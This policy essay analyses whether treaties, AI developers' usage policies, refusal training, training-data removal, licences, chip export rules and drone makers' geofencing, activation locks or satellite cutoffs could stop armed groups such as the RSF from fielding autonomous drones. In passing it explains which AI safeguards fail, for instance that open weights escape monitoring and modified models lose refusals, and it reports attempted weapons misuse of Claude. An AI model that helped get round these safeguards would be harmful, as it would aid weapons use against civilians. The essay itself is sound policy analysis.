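Rebels cannot join a weapons treaty, but international law can still bind them. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions applies to "each Party to the conflict" in a civil war, whether or not it is a government. Lawyers usually justify this by arguing that a state can accept obligations on behalf of everyone in its territory, including those fighting it.

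The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) originally covered wars between states. In 2001 its members extended it to civil wars, requiring every party to such a war to follow its rules. But they also allowed later protocols to change or exclude this, so the negotiators of a protocol on autonomous weapons could choose not to bind armed groups. The rules apply only to civil wars in countries that have accepted them. As of 2024, Sudan had signed the convention but not ratified it, and neither Libya nor Myanmar had joined.

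Even where a treaty applies, rebels have little reason to obey it, because their government can usually prosecute them just for fighting, whether or not they use banned weapons. Groups that want recognition may have more reason to comply. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, invites armed groups to sign pledges that mirror treaties they cannot join. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement, then fighting the government in Khartoum, signed the landmine pledge in 2001, and the government ratified the landmine treaty two years later. The RSF now has a rival administration and wants others to take it seriously, which gives outsiders some leverage. But it has also committed atrocities openly, so a pledge on autonomous drones would mean little without inspections.

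A treaty would be more likely to restrain armed groups by binding the states that supply them. If it banned states from transferring autonomous weapons, a government that had joined would break its commitment by giving the RSF drones that can choose their own targets, whatever the RSF had agreed to. The ban would face the same enforcement problem as an embargo, and it would also be difficult to prove from a drone's wreckage that it was autonomous.

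## Controls built into AI models, chips and drones

Companies can build limits into their own products. An AI developer can close a customer's account or keep dangerous material out of a model's training, and a drone maker can program its drones not to take off near an airport. These limits don't depend on the Security Council, and some could cover small goods that export rules miss.

A built-in limit works either by requiring the product to contact the company during use, so the company can refuse, or by leaving the dangerous ability out of the product. Both are hard to apply to drone guidance software, because it runs without a connection and needs the same ability to follow a truck whether the drone is filming or attacking.

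### Which limits reach which software

An armed group could use a large AI model to write code or sort through documents, either through the developer's online service or by running an open-weight model on computers it chooses. The drone itself would need much smaller software, such as an object detector, which labels things in a picture, or a tracking algorithm, which follows whatever the pilot has marked.

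| Control | Large model used through its developer's service | Open-weight general model | Small open object detector | Tracking algorithm without machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and monitoring | Work while the group needs the service | None after download, unless a hosting company runs the model | None | None |
| Refusal training | Works, but not every time | Weaker, because users can modify the model | Nothing to refuse: pictures go in and labels come out | Nothing to train |
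| Removing dangerous training data | Partly works | Partly works, and still applies after download | Little use, because the data are ordinary pictures | No training data |
| Licence terms | The company can close the account | Enforceable only in court | Enforceable only in court | Anyone can rewrite the method from its published description |
| Limits on publication | The developer already keeps the model to itself | Work only before release | Too late for existing detectors | Decades too late |

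The controls get weaker from left to right, while the software gets more useful on a drone.

### Models that stay on the developer's computers

Every request to an online model passes through its developer's systems, so the company can block an answer or ban a user. The largest developers forbid weapons work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and putting weapons on drones. It also bans tracking people without their consent, listing "battlefield management" as an example of such tracking. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons".

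Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to their policies for governments. Anthropic can write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI approves national security uses case by case. OpenAI has said its agreement with the US military still rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. An armed group cannot sign such a contract, so these policies, like export controls, favour recognised governments.

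Anthropic has found several attempts to use its model Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026). The company drew on such misuse when it rewrote its policy, as it explains in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Monitoring therefore catches some weapons projects, but the number of detected attempts does not show how many the company missed.

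A developer also has to know who its users are. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Without such a rule, many people whom OpenAI has never checked could use its models through a reseller's account.

The main difficulty is that harmless and harmful requests can look the same. Someone who asks for code to keep a moving object centered in a camera's view may be filming a bicycle race. If developers refused all such requests, they would turn away many filmmakers, farmers and rescue teams to stop a few armed groups. Once a user has the code, it runs on a drone without further contact with the developer.

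Anthropic has separate rules for lawful machines that Claude steers without a person approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Terminal guidance, by contrast, is meant to keep a drone going to its target after the link breaks, so a drone that followed Anthropic's rule would be of little use against jamming.

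### How long the limits on closed models last

Limits on closed models matter less once an open-weight model can do the same work. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did not measure the lag for weapons software, which could be longer or shorter.

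Some open models are hard to run. The files of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and running it at a useful speed takes a cluster of data-centre chips. An armed group would probably have to rent access from a hosting company, which could check accounts and monitor use much as the developer does. Smaller open models run on a good laptop, where no company can monitor their use.

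### What Moonshot's data removal achieved

Moonshot tested how much a developer can achieve by removing dangerous material before release. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, it noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, traces the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later, trial-and-error stage of training. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

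It then measured how often each version could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, along with that of a rival open model:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
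| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

With the security data, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. Removing that data cut the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The removal would slow some attackers, but the model kept most of its skill, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find its weak points.

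Removing the data probably did little harm to the model's ordinary coding ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on a general coding test, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The exact effect is unknown because the comparison with and without the data covers only hacking. The removal also probably makes the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is likely to be worse at finding them.

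DeepSeek's score shows the limits of one company acting alone, since anyone who wanted a better hacking model could download a rival's. Moonshot had the more modest aim of not letting its open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). A government could hold all its developers to one standard. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban sending AI technology for generating malware abroad and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws.

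### Why this would not work for vision models

Moonshot could at least identify and remove security material. This is harder for a vision model because the dangerous data are pictures of trucks and people, which a detector also needs for road safety or for finding a lost hiker. Its developer could leave out pictures of tanks and rocket launchers, but many fighters in Sudan and Mali drive pickups. Users can also train a small detector on their own pictures, as Ukrainian developers do.

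Refusal training does not help either. A chatbot can sometimes tell from a written request what the user wants, but a detector receives only a picture, which doesn't show whether the drone is carrying a camera or a bomb. Small detectors are also easy to copy and hide because their files are often less than 50 megabytes. Kimi K3 is more than 30,000 times that size.

Terminal guidance needs only a tracker, and tracking doesn't require machine learning. In 1967 the US Navy was already using the Walleye, a glide bomb whose television camera locked on to a patch of contrast that the pilot had chosen. In 1981 the computer scientists Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade published a method for following part of a picture from one frame to the next, which students still learn. Modern trackers are much better, but no limit on AI models could stop people from using the older methods.

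### Licences and limits on publication

Many open-weight licences set conditions on use that protect the developer's business rather than the public. The licence for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, was a standard open licence with one added condition. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. K3's licence is more restrictive, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

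Even a licence that bans military use is hard to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an experimental military chatbot on Meta's open-weight Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military use. The threat of a copyright claim is unlikely to deter a group that already risks prosecution for war crimes. It could discourage some drone manufacturers from installing open software in weapons for export, because those with foreign customers and bank accounts have more to lose.

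Developers could instead stop publishing the best detectors. Joseph Redmon, who created one of the most popular families of open detectors, gave up computer vision research in February 2020 because of its military uses and its effect on privacy. Other developers released an improved version two months later. If all developers stopped, they would at most delay better detectors, since copies of the existing ones are on computers all over the world.

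Finished guidance systems offer a better chance of control, because the company that sells them can keep the software secret and tie it to particular drones. It could also make the software expire unless the original buyer renews it, so drones passed on to an armed group would eventually lose their guidance. But few armies would accept a weapon that a foreign company could switch off in the middle of a war, and a government that meant to arm rebels could keep renewing the software.

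### Why chip controls miss small processors

American export rules for AI chips aim to limit who can train and run the most powerful models. The version that the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023 gives each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a US licence for export to many countries. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives a score of about 15,800. A small AI processor of the kind that fits on a drone might perform 40 trillion, for a score of 320, a fifteenth of the threshold. Some chips below the threshold also need a licence, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. The US government has several times changed which countries can buy the powerful chips, but those changes do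 not affect the small ones.

Governments could lower the threshold, but not far enough to cover chips that can run small detectors without also covering ordinary phones, cars and security cameras. A small detector needs roughly 10 billion operations to examine one picture, or 0.3 trillion operations a second at 30 pictures a second. A chip with a score of 2.4 could in principle do this. A threshold of 2.4 would be 2,000 times stricter than the present one, and it would still miss simple trackers, which can need even less computing power.

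Location checks have a similar problem. In May 2025 the American senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make advanced chips report their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. Such reporting is practical for a data-centre chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars and stays connected to a network, but a drone's processor may never go online once installed.

Governments can also ban sales of ordinary chips to a particular country. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan did this to Russia, using a shared list of 50 kinds of goods that includes common processors. The ban raised Russia's costs, but Ukrainian investigators have kept finding Western chips in Russian drones. An armed group would be even harder to cut off, because the processors for several hundred guided drones would fit in a few suitcases. A group whose foreign backers supply finished drones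 would not have to import processors at all.

### No-fly zones and DJI's retreat

Drone makers have more control over some of their aircraft than chip makers have over processors. How much depends on who built the drone and whether it needs a connection:

| Limit | Camera quadcopter | FPV drone built from parts | Long-range one-way attack drone | MALE drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly zones in the drone's software | Possible, if the maker enforces them | Usually absent | Unlikely | Unlikely |
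| Remote identification | Common | Only if the builder adds it | Unlikely | Not designed for military missions |
| Activation lock | Common when the drone is new | Usually absent | Only if the supplier wants one | Only if the supplier wants one |
| Satellite-link cut-off | No effect on a direct radio link | Usually no effect | Works only if the drone uses a link | Shortens its reach |

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013. The drone compared its position with a stored map and would not enter a restricted area (Fortune, 2015), although users with verified accounts could unlock some areas. DJI now says that the system was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that a drone would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive places.

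The company has also used the zones in a war. In 2017 it closed much of Iraq and Syria to its drones while the Islamic State was using consumer quadcopters to drop bombs. The group was losing Mosul in the same months, so it is hard to tell what the closure achieved.

In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block drones that Russian forces were using. DJI replied that it could block flights across the whole country if the government formally asked, but that this would affect every DJI drone there. Ukrainian troops relied on the same models, so a countrywide block would have hurt them too. A similar block in Myanmar would hurt the resistance more than the army.

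DJI has since stopped enforcing the zones. A pilot near an airport or a government building now sees a warning and can keep flying. DJI made this change in the European Union in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. It began doing the same everywhere else on 17 November 2025, with farm drones to follow from December, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

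DJI had practical reasons for the change. Its maps did not always match national rules, so pilots with official permission still had to wait hours or days for the company to unlock their drones. DJI argues that the delays were worst for public safety agencies doing life-saving work. It also points out that aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible, and that it saw no evidence of greater risk after the change in Europe. Aid agencies that map floods or survey camps for displaced people would face the same delays if DJI blocked flights in a war zone.

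Enforced no-fly zones did not stop every banned flight, even in a rich country at peace. In January 2025, days before the American change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles despite a temporary flight ban. A drone had to be online before take-off to learn of a new ban, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. In a war, front lines move and the internet often fails, which would leave many drones with outdated maps of the zones.

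DJI's switch from enforced zones to warnings probably changed little at the front in Sudan or Myanmar. The zones mainly protected airports and other sensitive sites, and the armed groups' most damaging attacks on such sites have used FPV drones or large military drones, neither of which is likely to carry DJI's maps. But enforced zones might have stopped some unskilled attackers with a new quadcopter, which warnings will not do. DJI still has the maps and the software, so it could probably restore the limits in a later update, though drones that never go online would not receive it.

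### Remote identification

Remote identification makes a drone broadcast an identification number by radio. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, DJI presents it as a better way to enforce the law than no-fly zones. The American version also broadcasts the position of the drone and its controller, so police can find a careless pilot. Guards at an aid warehouse or civilian airport could use it to tell a registered survey drone from an unknown one and avoid shooting down the wrong aircraft.

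At the front, the same signal helps the enemy find the pilot. Fedorov complained in 2022 that Russian forces were using DJI's receivers to locate Ukrainian drone crews. Fighters therefore have a strong reason not to broadcast it, and aid workers who obey the rules could expose themselves to attack. Areas under RSF control may also have no independent police to act on the signal.

### Activation locks and satellite links

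Many consumer drones need their maker's approval over the internet before the first flight. The maker could refuse to activate new drones in a war zone, or any it knows are stolen. This is more precise than blocking flights over a whole area, because it can single out one shipment or even one drone. But activation happens only once, so refusing it cannot stop a drone that its first owner activated lawfully and later sold. Makers could require fresh approval every month, but a rescue team in an area with no internet would then be unable to use its drones.

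Satellite companies have a more lasting form of control, because a terminal needs their network every time it connects. SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet service, said in October 2025 that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. In February 2026, after Russian forces had put Starlink on attack drones, it began to restrict service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list, which let it cut off the Russian drones while keeping Ukrainian forces online.

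The Ukrainian method depended on a government that could register terminals and that SpaceX was willing to trust. In Sudan, the army and the RSF would each want to decide which terminals to register. Civilians also depend on Starlink. When SpaceX threatened in 2024 to cut off users in countries where it had no licence, including Sudan, dozens of aid and rights organisations objected that people there had few other ways to receive money or call for help. RSF fighters control some of the places where civilians pay to get online, so cutting off the group's terminals would disconnect those civilians too.

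Cutting satellite links would not ground most of the drones in these wars. Quadcopters and FPV drones use a direct radio link or a cable. A MALE drone without a satellite link can still fly within radio range of its ground station, typically 200 to 300 kilometres. A long-range one-way attack drone on a preset route may use no data link at all. It may need satellite positioning, but GPS and its Chinese and Russian equivalents broadcast one-way signals that any receiver can use, so their operators cannot deny them to one user without denying them to everyone nearby.
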